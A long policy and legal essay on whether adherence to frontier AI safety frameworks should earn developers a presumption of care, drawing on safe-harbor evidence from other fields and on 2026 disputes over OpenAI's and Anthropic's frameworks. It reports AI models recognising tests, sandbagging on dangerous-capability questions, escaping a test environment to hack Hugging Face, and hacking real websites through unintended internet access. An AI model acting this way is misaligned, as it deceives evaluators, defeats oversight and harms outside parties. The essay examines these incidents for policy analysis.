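Anthropic does explain its revisions. Version 3.0, of February 24, 2026, dropped the company's commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds, and Anthropic released four more versions by July 8. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the watchdog group the Midas Project). He does not think Anthropic gave in to that pressure. But the danger he describes exists in any strict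 framework, because the people who run the tests know what a bad result would mean for the company. A presumption would add to the pressure, because a company that admitted to crossing a threshold and then failed to add the promised safeguards would also lose its legal protection.

A company can also be more cautious in practice than its framework requires. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30, 2026, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. A jury could give the company credit for such a decision whether or not any framework required it.

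OpenAI's latest revision is harder to interpret. On August 18, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after an unreleased model, Astra, came close to the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. The timing looks suspicious, but two weeks later OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had met the existing threshold and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI had also introduced monitoring that adds about 20% in computing overhead, which a company would not do if it only wanted to look compliant.

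If lawmakers create a presumption, they should specify which version of the framework counts. One option is to measure the developer against the version in force six months before release, unless a later one is stricter.

The presumption would also have to specify which document counts. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and handles legal requirements in separate documents. Just before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy that law. Gallagher finds this framework much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. A presumption tied to the compliance framework would protect Anthropic for following it, even if the company had departed from the stronger Responsible Scaling Policy.

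### What the tests can establish

Even under a precise and stable framework, a developer's case for adequacy depends on its dangerous-capability evaluations. These can prove that a model is dangerous more easily than that it is safe. If testers get working instructions for a dangerous task, the model can provide them, but if they get none, either the model lacks the ability or the testers failed to bring it out. Trying to bring out a model's full abilities is known as elicitation, and it includes giving the model tools, training it further on the task, and trying many times.

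Suppose the model in the invented case gave useful help with a crucial step in 2% of attempts. Treating each attempt as independent, the chance that fifty attempts would all fail is

0.98^50 ≈ 36%.

The company could easily have seen no successful attempts. At 95% confidence, fifty failures in a row show only that the success rate is below about 6%. Attackers who made 500 attempts over several months would have had a better than 99.9% chance of getting useful help at least once, although they would also have had to recognize it.

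Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on accounting for how further training or better tools could make a model more capable after testing. Microsoft did better by promising to retest its models at least every six months. No company scored above 25% on letting outsiders vet its test methods.

Some models also behave differently when they are being tested. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), warns that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that the company's models might have stronger hidden capabilities, and might recognize tests more often, than the company believes.

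A developer may also rely on good test results from a different model. On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that the existing ones for Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later added that Google had run additional safety evaluations. Whether this complied with Google's framework is disputed separately, but the older tests were weak evidence of adequate risk management, because a model that has improved so much at reasoning may have improved at dangerous tasks too. Repeating every test after every small update would be wasteful, so somebody has to judge when old results no longer apply.

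Finally, developers mostly test for dangers they have already thought of. Frameworks typically cover two to four categories, such as cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the twelve frameworks scored zero on looking for unknown kinds of risk, and the other three scored at most 10%. In an early version of its framework, OpenAI promised a dedicated effort to find new categories, but the later version in the study did not include that promise. Listing a danger also doesn't mean a company can handle it. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, and the companies mostly described research they hoped to do. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, so loss of control is no longer hypothetical.

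The tests are still useful. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Because those companies treated doubt as a reason for caution, a weak test was more likely to lead to extra safeguards than to a release without them. Under the same rule, the company in the invented case would have had to add safeguards, because a few days of single questions could not have ruled out the danger. Adherence is much better evidence of care when a framework requires developers to add safeguards unless they can rule out the danger.

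### Safety cases

A safety case addresses adequacy more directly because it is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system poses an acceptable level of risk. Engineers have long used safety cases for things like nuclear plants. For an AI model, the argument usually takes one of three forms: the model lacks the dangerous ability, safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful on its own. The third form would not help in the invented case, where the danger came from human attackers.

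The company's records showed that it had run every test in its framework. A safety case would have had to state a conclusion, such as that the model could not substantially help three determined people make a pathogen, and explain how the tests supported it. The families' expert could have challenged that explanation, because a model's answers to single questions are weak evidence of how much it could help over months of collaboration.

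Writing out the argument also shows how its parts depend on each other. Suppose the company was 80% sure that the model lacked the ability, and that strong safeguards would have had a 70% chance of stopping an attack if it was wrong. If the two failed independently, having both would have given a 94% chance that at least one protected the public. But the framework required strong safeguards only if the tests found the ability. They did not, so the company released the model without those safeguards, leaving the chance at 80%. The gap would not have appeared in its records, because the company had followed every step.

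Anthropic's August report sets out numbered claims about particular models, such as that they are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities," and lists what could undermine them. Several claims are cautious, for instance that some kinds of catastrophic harm are only "somewhat likely to be mitigated." That candor makes the report more useful to a regulator, and possibly to someone suing the company.

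A safety case can still be wrong, and a developer that writes its own will tend to find it convincing. Requiring safety cases in the framework does not solve this, because adherence would then show only that the developer had written one. Google DeepMind's framework uses safety cases, but in version 3.0 the company weakened its promise to update them, saying only that it may do so if necessary. A presumption would be better justified if it applied only when an independent reviewer had accepted the safety case for the model that caused the harm.

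### The first year of SB 53

California's SB 53 has not yet shown whether developers that follow their frameworks take adequate care. In a Carnegie report published on November 10, 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat the law as a way to produce evidence about risk and safety practices, so that lawmakers can make better policy later. They note that serious risks went from hypothetical to documented in the year after the law passed, as models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases.

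The report lists basic choices California still faces in carrying out the law, including which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. The level of detail matters for a presumption because, until California decides it, nobody can say what a developer proves by following a framework.

Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen the organizations that evaluate models and make sure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. For example, the state did not consider the Hugging Face attack reportable. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, thinks the law should have covered it. The Carnegie report also calls for a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research, which could make a framework obsolete faster than a yearly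 review can update it.

### Data that could settle the question

Counting disasters will not settle whether following a framework shows that risk is adequately managed. In the earlier economic example, the chance of disaster per model was 0.2% with due care and 0.3% with the weaker program. Researchers would need about 39,000 models in each group to detect that difference reliably by the usual statistical standards.

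A more practical study would estimate the two pass rates from the opening example. Independent experts would judge how well developers had managed the risks of a sample of releases, without knowing whether the developers had followed their frameworks. Auditors would separately judge adherence, and researchers would compare the results. Even a small sample would be useful, since out of twenty careless releases, about twelve would pass if the true rate were 60%, but only about three if it were 15%.

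Retesting would show how often a model is wrongly found to be below a danger threshold. Skilled outsiders could spend months testing models that developers had tested for days or weeks, and report how many were above a threshold. Lawmakers could then require longer tests where short ones missed the most models above a threshold. It would also help to record every case in which a model came close to a threshold, and whether the developer added safeguards, ran more tests or changed the framework.

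There is now some of the access needed to estimate how many careless developers pass. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, 2026, announced that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. From 2028, Illinois's compulsory audits will add information about whether developers follow their frameworks. The estimate also requires that assessors be free to publish unfavorable findings, but none of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored included a promise not to interfere with outside reports.

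## Have safe harbors in other fields produced care or paperwork?

Even if following a framework reveals little about how careful a developer is today, legal protection could be worthwhile if it led developers to take more care. Supporters expect it would. Critics, including the California Senate committee that warned of "check-the-box" safety, expect developers to produce whatever documents earn the protection and do little else.

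American law has offered similar rewards to employers with anti-discrimination procedures, factories that report their own violations, doctors who follow guidelines and companies that follow cybersecurity standards. The best evidence of real care comes from environmental law, where facilities with good records had fewer toxic releases after they promised to police themselves. In employment law, judges often gave employers credit for procedures without asking whether they worked. There is very little evidence either way in medicine or cybersecurity.

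### Employment law and unexamined procedures

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, sex and certain other characteristics. Federal discrimination statutes do not explicitly require a written anti-discrimination policy or a grievance procedure, but many employers adopted both, and their lawyers began citing them in court as evidence of fair treatment.

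In 1998 the Supreme Court created a defense of this kind in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*. An employer can escape liability for some harassment by supervisors if it proves it took reasonable care to prevent and promptly correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its procedures. The defense is not available if the harassment ended in a firing, demotion, or similar action.

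In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) studied a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of such procedures that an employer had not discriminated. In the process they call "legal endogeneity", companies respond to a vague law by inventing procedures, the procedures spread until people see them as compliance, and judges eventually adopt the same view. AI frameworks have followed a similar path so far, from voluntary documents to legal requirements.

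*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same opinions to examine who won. Trained law students recorded how each judge had treated 45 kinds of policy and procedure. A judge was counted as deferring to a procedure if the judge used it as evidence of nondiscrimination without examining whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Judges who examined a procedure even minimally were not counted as deferring to it, so the study probably understates how often judges took procedures on trust.

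One example is *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), in which an employee alleged that her supervisor had harassed her. The company's policy told her to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser, and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The judge ruled for the company anyway, writing that "any reasonable policy will do."

The judge in *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986) looked much more closely at how the company had applied its policy. The company had refused to promote a woman, citing its rule against employing relatives. The judge found that it had often ignored the rule for men whose wives worked there, that it had not mentioned the rule to her until she filed a complaint, and that promoting her would not have broken it. She won. In the invented case of the sixty deaths, a judge like the one in *Leopold* might be satisfied by the fact that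 the company had tested its model for help with biological weapons, while one like the judge in *McDowell* would ask what the testers had done.

Judges deferred more often over time. Deference appeared in 20% to 30% of trial court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in over 35% by 1999. In appeals court opinions, it rose from none before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s. Overall, judges deferred to nearly twice as many procedures as they examined and found adequate.

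Employees won at least a partial victory in 43% of the cases. After adjusting for factors such as the type of claim and the stage of the case, each procedure that a judge deferred to without examining it was associated with a drop of about two-thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything. An employee who would otherwise have had a 43% chance would have had about a 20% chance. The chance would have been almost the same, about 19%, if the judge had examined the procedure and found it adequate.

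These figures do not prove that deference caused employees to lose. A judge may decide for the employer first and mention its policies afterwards. Judges may also look less closely at those policies when a claim is weak, and the study did not measure how strong each claim was.

Krieger and colleagues tested whether conservative judges were simply using procedures as an excuse to rule against employees. Adjusting for the judge's politics barely changed the result, and deference by liberal judges was associated with an even larger drop in the employee's odds of winning. The pattern also held in 450 opinions on employers' requests for summary judgment, where the law forbids judges to draw inferences against the employee. The researchers think judges often treat a formal procedure as a sign of fairness without noticing. That is plausible, but weak claims could also explain the pattern in those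 450 opinions.

The study also does not show whether employers with these procedures discriminated less. In 2006 research that Krieger and colleagues cite, Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly found that diversity training and networking programs did little to increase the number of women and minorities in management. Agreements that held employers to goals and timetables for hiring or promoting women and minorities did increase it, and an outsider could check whether employers had met those goals.

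It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to AI. Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer when employees lacked clout and when the ruling turned on something judges could not observe, such as an employer's motives. The families in the invented case would have more clout than most employees because of the sixty deaths and their expert witness. A judge can also read a test protocol, so the quality of testing is easier to examine than a motive. But few judges know enough about AI evaluations to recognize a poor one without help.

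The study suggests that judges may give procedures too much credit even when the law does not require them to. A presumption for following a safety framework would reinforce that habit, especially at summary judgment.

### Krawiec's cosmetic compliance

If courts give credit for procedures they don't examine, companies have a reason to adopt procedures that look good and cost little. The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec made this argument in her 2003 paper *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*. She pointed out that several areas of American law reduce or remove a company's liability if it can show it had an "effective" internal compliance program. She found little evidence that such programs reduce misconduct and growing evidence that they don't.

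She attributes this to courts and agencies lacking the information to tell an effective program from an ineffective one. They can see that a company has a code of conduct, a training course and a compliance officer, but they can't easily see whether the officer has ever stopped a profitable project. A company can therefore reduce its liability without reducing its misconduct. The law then deters less than it should, and companies spend money on programs that protect nobody.

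Krawiec explains why a safe harbor could lead to paperwork but does not prove that it must. A lack of evidence that programs work does not show that they fail, and her review covers only research available in 2003. The strongest counterevidence comes from later studies of environmental self-policing.

### The EPA's reward for reporting violations

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted its audit policy in 1995 and revised it in 2000. The policy reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. A penalty generally has two parts, one for the seriousness of the violation and one for the money the company saved by committing it. A company that meets all the policy's conditions doesn't pay the first part, but the EPA can still recover the savings.

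The main conditions are that the company:

- finds the violation through a systematic audit or compliance program, and not through monitoring that the law already requires;
- discloses it within 21 days, before the government would probably have found it;
- corrects it, normally within 60 days, and takes steps to prevent a repeat;
- has not recently committed the same or a closely related violation at that facility;
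- did not cause serious actual harm.

A company that meets every condition except the systematic audit still gets 75% off the seriousness part.

The policy rewards a company for admitting that it broke a rule, whereas a presumption of care would reward a developer for proving that it followed one. The reward is also only a smaller government penalty, so neighbors whose water a factory has poisoned can still sue the factory.

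Whether the reward works depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a plant saved $200,000 by putting off a repair and faces another $300,000 for the seriousness of the violation. If it discloses the problem, it pays $200,000. If it stays silent and an inspector finds out, it pays $500,000. Counting only these penalties, and writing q for the chance of discovery, the plant saves money by disclosing if

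q × $500,000 > $200,000,

which means a chance of discovery above 40%. If inspectors rarely visit, the plant does better by keeping quiet.

#### When companies kept their promises

Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied whether companies that report their own violations police themselves better. Regulators apparently assumed so, since they shifted enforcement away from companies that had come forward. The companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves then improved both their compliance and their environmental performance, and Toffel and Short concluded that these companies had deserved the lighter enforcement.

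An earlier version of Toffel and Short's study, from 2008, found that facilities that committed to self-policing had, on average, fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and that regulators scrutinized them less. But it found strong evidence of both effects only at facilities with clean compliance records.

This evidence is better than any from the other three fields because it covers pollution as well as paperwork. But companies chose whether to disclose, and those that did may already have been planning to improve. Regulators also catch fewer violations at facilities they inspect less often, so a better compliance record may partly reflect fewer inspections. The fall in toxic releases is more convincing, though companies report much of the American data on these releases themselves.

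*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined when companies keep their promises to police themselves, using data on industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if the facilities had promised without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation is useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

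The finding about surveillance fits the calculation above, in which a plant gains by reporting itself only if inspectors are likely to catch it. It also suggests a danger in rewarding self-policing with fewer inspections. If regulators cut inspections too far, they remove the surveillance that seems to help make plants keep their promises.

The finding about threats is more awkward for supporters of a presumption. A developer that joins a scheme to avoid ruinous lawsuits may resemble a facility that promised to improve under threat from regulators. This inference comes from a different industry, and a general fear of lawsuits differs from a direct threat by a regulator. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a bigger legal reward would attract more careful developers.

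Frontier AI differs from the industries in these studies. The Clean Air Act covers thousands of facilities, violations are common, and inspectors can measure what comes out of a chimney. There are only a few frontier developers, and the disasters their frameworks are meant to prevent are rare. Smaller failures, such as skipping a promised test, reporting an incident late or leaving model weights poorly protected, should be much more common.

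The EPA's approach would suit those failures quite well. California could reduce its penalty for a developer that reported its own breach within three weeks and fixed it within two months. This would give developers a reason to look for their own mistakes, and the families in the invented case would keep their full claim. The reduction wouldn't help with undemanding frameworks, since a developer that promises little has few breaches to report.

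### Maine's trial of medical guidelines

Maine tried a protection closer to the one AI developers want. Doctors there complained, as developers do now, that they could not know the legal standard in advance. According to *Medical Malpractice* (1993), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, experts established the standard of care separately in each trial, after the injury. Many doctors therefore practiced "defensive medicine", ordering tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

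In 1990 the legislature set up a pilot program that made following an official guideline a legal defense. Committees made up of two-thirds physicians chose about 20 guidelines for anesthesiology, emergency medicine, obstetrics and gynecology, and radiology. Most came from national medical societies, and the state gave the guidelines the force of law from January 1992. A doctor who joined the program and followed a guideline could rely on it in court without calling an expert to explain the standard. A patient could not use the guideline against a doctor unless the doctor raised it first.

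One guideline covered neck X-rays after car accidents. Emergency doctors often X-rayed every patient who arrived strapped to a board because they feared missing a fracture and getting sued. Research had shown that a fracture was extremely unlikely in a conscious patient with no neck pain or neurological signs. The guideline set out when an X-ray was needed so doctors could safely skip unnecessary ones.

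More than 400 doctors joined, a majority of those eligible. The legislature extended the trial program to eight years and then let it expire. No doctor used the defense in a court case during those eight years.

The most likely reason is that the guidelines covered very little of medicine. A supporter of the project later guessed that they affected no more than 1% or 2% of cases. If each malpractice suit had a 1% chance of involving a guideline, there would be about a 37% chance that none of 100 suits involved one. At 2%, the chance would be about 13%, so finding none would not be very surprising in either case.

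Defense lawyers also worried that jurors would think badly of a doctor who seemed to treat patients from a checklist, and few wanted to be the first to test an unfamiliar statute. They feared that patients' lawyers would find a way to use the guidelines against doctors who had departed from them. Some doctors who did not take part told GAO they did not expect the guidelines to protect them, and a leading malpractice insurer had raised the same concern in a letter to its members.

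Even without being raised in court, the defense could have led doctors to order fewer X-rays, or patients' lawyers to turn down cases in which the doctor had followed a guideline. But GAO's *Maine Practice Guidelines* (1995) reported that there was too little data to tell whether the guidelines had affected defensive medicine. The state's main insurer kept its claims in six incompatible systems, doctors recorded diagnoses and procedures inconsistently, and many other factors could have changed the number of tests.

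Maine therefore provides no evidence that a safe harbor leads to either care or paperwork. It does show that a legislature can wait a long time without learning what effect a safe harbor has. Coverage would be less of a problem for AI, because a framework applies to every major model a company releases. But catastrophic harm is much rarer than medical injury, so decades might pass before courts rule on a presumption for AI developers.

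Maine also had better standards to work with than frontier AI does. Its X-ray guideline rested on studies of patients, most of whom had no fracture. Nobody has comparable data on how long to test whether an AI model can help with biological weapons. And Maine wanted doctors to stop ordering unnecessary tests, whereas the main worry about frontier developers is that they will run too few. Success in Maine would therefore have been evidence that protection reduces waste, and only indirect evidence that it improves safety.

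### Ohio's cybersecurity defense and its successors

Since November 2018, the Ohio Data Protection Act has given companies an affirmative defense when customers sue them over a data breach. It applies to tort claims that the company failed to use reasonable security controls. To qualify, the company must have written and followed a cybersecurity program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or the ISO 27000 standards. The requirements depend on the company's size, its resources and the sensitivity of its data. If the framework changes, the company has a year to conform to the new version.

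For example, thieves might steal customers' records from a retailer through a known server flaw that the retailer had not fixed. If the retailer's program set a 30-day deadline for fixing such flaws and this one had been open for 90 days, the retailer did not follow its program and would probably lose the defense. If the deadline was 120 days, the court would have to decide whether that limit reasonably conformed to NIST's framework, which sets no single deadline. That dispute would be about adequacy, like the families' case against the developer.

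Ohio's safe harbor at least gives courts an outside standard for judging adequacy, as Colorado's repealed AI Act and the Texas AI law did for AI.

Other states have followed with different rewards and conditions:

- Utah created a similar defense in 2021, but a company loses it if it knew of a threat, failed to act on it in reasonable time, and suffered a breach as a result.
- Connecticut, also in 2021, protected qualifying companies only from punitive damages, and made an exception for gross negligence.
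- Iowa adopted a defense like Ohio's in 2023.
- Tennessee went further in 2024 by shielding companies from class actions over cybersecurity incidents unless they were grossly negligent or worse, without requiring them to follow any framework.
- Texas protected businesses with fewer than 250 employees from punitive damages in 2025, with lighter requirements for the smallest.

Florida's legislature passed its own version in 2024, but Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed it. He objected that protecting companies for substantial compliance would encourage them to do the minimum.

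No published study appears to have measured whether any of these laws reduced breaches, and there is little sign that companies have relied on the defense in court. This doesn't mean the laws have failed, because many data breach suits settle or end on preliminary questions, such as whether the customers suffered a real injury, before a court considers the company's security. A company that raises the defense must also open its security records to the people suing it, which may make settling more attractive.

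Of the four fields, cybersecurity most resembles frontier AI. The immediate harm usually comes from criminals, attackers adapt to new defenses, and victims can't see what precautions a company took. But data breaches happen every day, so insurers and researchers have learned a good deal about which precautions help. Developers have no such record of AI-assisted pathogen attacks. Cybersecurity frameworks are also older and come from outside bodies, while a frontier developer writes its own.

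### Features that separate care from box-ticking

The table compares what the four rules require of a company. The employment row covers only the harassment defense, and the cybersecurity row covers only Ohio's law.

| Rule | Outside inspection | Check on outcomes | Disclosure of problems | Prompt correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment defense | None required | None required | None required | Reasonable care to correct harassment promptly |
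| EPA audit policy | Regulators inspect facilities | Regulators can measure pollution | Within 21 days | Normally within 60 days |
| Maine's medical guidelines | None required | None required | None required | None required |
| Ohio's cybersecurity defense | None required | None required | None required | A year to adopt changes in the framework |

The EPA's policy is the only one with all four features and the only one with good evidence of real improvement. That suggests the features may help, but it proves little by itself, because the fields differ in many other ways and nobody measured outcomes properly in Maine or Ohio.

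Outside inspection has the most direct evidence behind it. Short and Toffel found that facilities under closer surveillance kept their promises more often than those under less. For AI, this favors repeated inspections over a single certificate issued before release.

The support for outcome checks is weaker and comes mainly from the employment agreements with goals and timetables, which changed who became a manager when vaguer programs did not. AI disasters are too rare to measure outcomes by, but retesting by skilled outsiders could serve as the outcome check.

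The case for requiring disclosure and prompt correction is an inference, because every company that earned the EPA's discount had to disclose and correct its violation. The studies could not compare these companies with any that got the discount without doing either. The inference is still fairly strong, since disclosure would only bring trouble to a company that could hide a problem and keep its protection. In the invented case, the attackers worked with the model for months. A company that had to look for misuse after release, report what it found within three weeks and fix it within two months might have stopped them.

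The list should also include a company's record. Both lines of environmental research found that companies with poor records were worse at keeping their promises, and the EPA denies its discount to recent repeat offenders. A legislature could likewise deny the presumption to any developer that had recently broken an important commitment in its framework. This would not help with new companies, which have no record.

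It is harder to establish which features of a safe harbor go with paperwork. Evidence from employment law suggests that safe harbors start to produce paperwork when the people granting the protection do not examine the procedure that earns it. But the study of 1,024 opinions measured what judges did, not whether easy victories led employers to adopt emptier procedures. Krawiec's theory predicts that they would. Krieger and colleagues expect the same, because other employers learn from each decision that rewards an ineffective procedure that such a procedure is enough.

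The evidence therefore favors having regulators reduce penalties for honest reporting over having courts presume care. In the environmental studies, the companies that improved got lighter treatment from an agency that could inspect them again the next year, which a court could not do.

### Studies that would settle the point

Cybersecurity is the best field for testing whether a safe harbor changes what companies do, because it has thousands of companies and some existing data. Outsiders can scan a company's public servers without its help and see how quickly it fixes known flaws. Researchers could use archived scans to compare companies that do most of their business in Ohio with similar ones in states without a safe harbor, before and after Ohio adopted its law in 2018. If the Ohio companies began fixing flaws faster than the others, the law probably produced some care. If they only wrote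 more policies, the critics would have a good case. The study should focus on local companies, because those that operate nationally would make the difference between states harder to detect.

There are too few frontier developers for a study like that, but a regulator could run an experiment within each company. It could pick test areas at random for each developer and announce in January that outsiders would repeat the developer's tests in those areas that year. If a developer tested its models' ability to help with biological weapons much more thoroughly when it expected outsiders to repeat the tests, inspection was producing care. If its tests were equally thorough either way, inspection mattered less than the environmental research suggests.

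A mock trial could test whether a presumption makes jurors less attentive to the quality of a developer's tests. All participants would read about the attack that killed sixty people. Half would learn that the company had tested its model for a few days with single questions, and the other half would learn that skilled biologists had tested it for months. Within each group, half would also hear the judge say that the law presumes a company was careful if it followed its framework.

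Without that instruction, perhaps 65% of jurors would find the company careless after the short tests and 25% after the long ones, a gap of 40 points. If the instruction changed those figures to 45% and 20%, the gap would shrink to 25 points, meaning that jurors gave less weight to the quality of the tests. Researchers would need about 1,150 participants to detect a change of that size reliably by the usual statistical standards.

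## What evidence should defeat a claim of adherence?

A developer that wants credit for following its framework will start by producing its own records, and the four positions disagree about what evidence should rebut them. Supporters of a safe harbor would usually accept only proof that the developer lied or was reckless. Supporters of verification would also accept evidence of anything the developer hid from its verifier. Opponents of a presumption would let the jury hear all the evidence and decide how much weight to give each piece. Under the split rule, a regulator could reopen the matter on almost any new information, because it can revise its decision again later, and injured people would have no presumption to overcome.

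The presumption arises only if the developer followed its framework (the basic fact), so proof that the developer broke it prevents the presumption from arising. Evidence that the tests or safeguards were too weak instead challenges the presumed fact, that risk management was adequate. How much of that evidence is enough depends on the kind of presumption.

### Skipped tests, missing safeguards and exceptions

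The clearest evidence against adherence is that the developer skipped a required test or ran it too late. Suppose a framework requires a company to test, before release, whether a model can help with biological weapons, and the company finishes the test a week after release. Even if the model passes, the result cannot have informed the decision to release it. The company will argue that the pass shows the delay did no harm. That is a good defense to a negligence claim, because plaintiffs must prove that carelessness caused the harm, but the company should still lose the presumption, which is meant to reward testing before release.

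Missing safeguards are usually worse. If a model has crossed a danger threshold and its developer releases it without the promised filters, the public faces the danger the framework identified.

Exceptions are harder to judge, since every developer will sometimes have a sensible reason to depart from its plan. It matters a great deal whether the developer recorded the departure and the reason at the time. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), its safety report on a coding model, discloses that OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks in one cybersecurity test because of technical problems. The six missing tasks could not have led to weaker safeguards, because the model passed the test's threshold anyway and OpenAI treated it as dangerous.

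A sensible rule would deny the presumption if the departure from the framework both concerned the kind of harm that later occurred and could have changed the release decision or the safeguards. In the pathogen case, the company would then not lose the presumption over a late cybersecurity test. Lawyers for the families would object that a company careless about one test is probably careless about others. The inference is fair, and the jury could still hear about the late test as ordinary evidence.

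### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity, on February 5, 2026. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework bars the release of a High model until safeguards are in place. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the framework and therefore SB 53.

OpenAI had added safeguards against people who might use the model for hacking. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that The Midas Project's complaint concerned different safeguards, against the model itself acting deceptively, hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research. The group said the framework required these for any model with High cybersecurity risk, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

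OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded the wording was "ambiguous". In its view, the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests had not shown such autonomy, and its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. However, OpenAI also said it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies.

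Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, thought that the wording was clear and that OpenAI had not followed it. The Midas Project argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

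OpenAI's safety report contains evidence for both sides. The model completed 80% of the scenarios in a simulated hacking exercise, up from 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But in a separate test by the security company Irregular, a near-final version completed none of the multi-stage attacks it was asked to plan and carry out.

The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and no public ruling on the complaint appears to have followed.

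The dispute revived in July, after OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that the agents had apparently worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the disputed safeguards were now. But the incident involved two newer models, so it is weak evidence of what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February. It is better evidence about the newer models, which seemed to need the safeguards even under OpenAI's reading of its framework.

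The July incident raised another question about adherence, because OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of any model that reached its highest threshold, "Critical", until it had specified stronger safeguards. Johnston thought that, on a plain reading, the hacking models had reached that threshold. But he acknowledged that the flaws in this attack may not have been severe enough, since the threshold refers to finding unknown software flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold but promised a technical report after its review. It later announced that another model, Astra, had met the threshold.

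The outcome of these disputes can depend on who has to prove adherence. Suppose a court finds the evidence on GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy evenly balanced. If the Attorney General sues for a penalty, the state has to prove a violation, so OpenAI wins. If OpenAI claims the presumption in a negligence suit, it has to prove that it followed its framework, so it doesn't get the presumption. A developer with a vague framework could therefore avoid penalties but still fail to earn protection. This would give it a reason to write clearly, provided courts do not accept the developer's reading of an unclear passage merely because it is possible.

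### Warnings, weak tests and uncorrected problems

Claimants can also accept that the developer followed its framework but argue that it was still careless. Internal warnings are often the most persuasive evidence of this, because they show that somebody at the company saw the problem in time. But a good safety team will produce many warnings, and some will turn out to be right by chance. A company with no warnings on file may have staff who are afraid to write them. A jury therefore learns more from how managers responded to a warning than from the warning itself. A reasoned reply can help the developer, even if it turns out to be wrong. If managers never replied to a warning about a specific danger that later killed people, that is strong evidence of carelessness.

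Proof that a developer's tests were too weak to find a danger usually comes from experts, but sometimes it comes from the developer's own outside testers. Apollo Research tested a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex and found that the model sometimes underperformed on purpose on questions about subjects such as biology or chemistry. A low score might therefore understate what the model can do. OpenAI treated the model as High risk in biology too, so it did not rely on a low score. A developer that received the same finding and released its model because of a low score would have much more to explain.

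Incidents that a developer knows about and leaves uncorrected are also good evidence, but only from the time the developer learns of them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) says that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed, in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous uses. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the company's report, describes another lapse, in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation. Three of those cases involved hacking real websites. Anthropic found out only through a large review prompted by the events at OpenAI.

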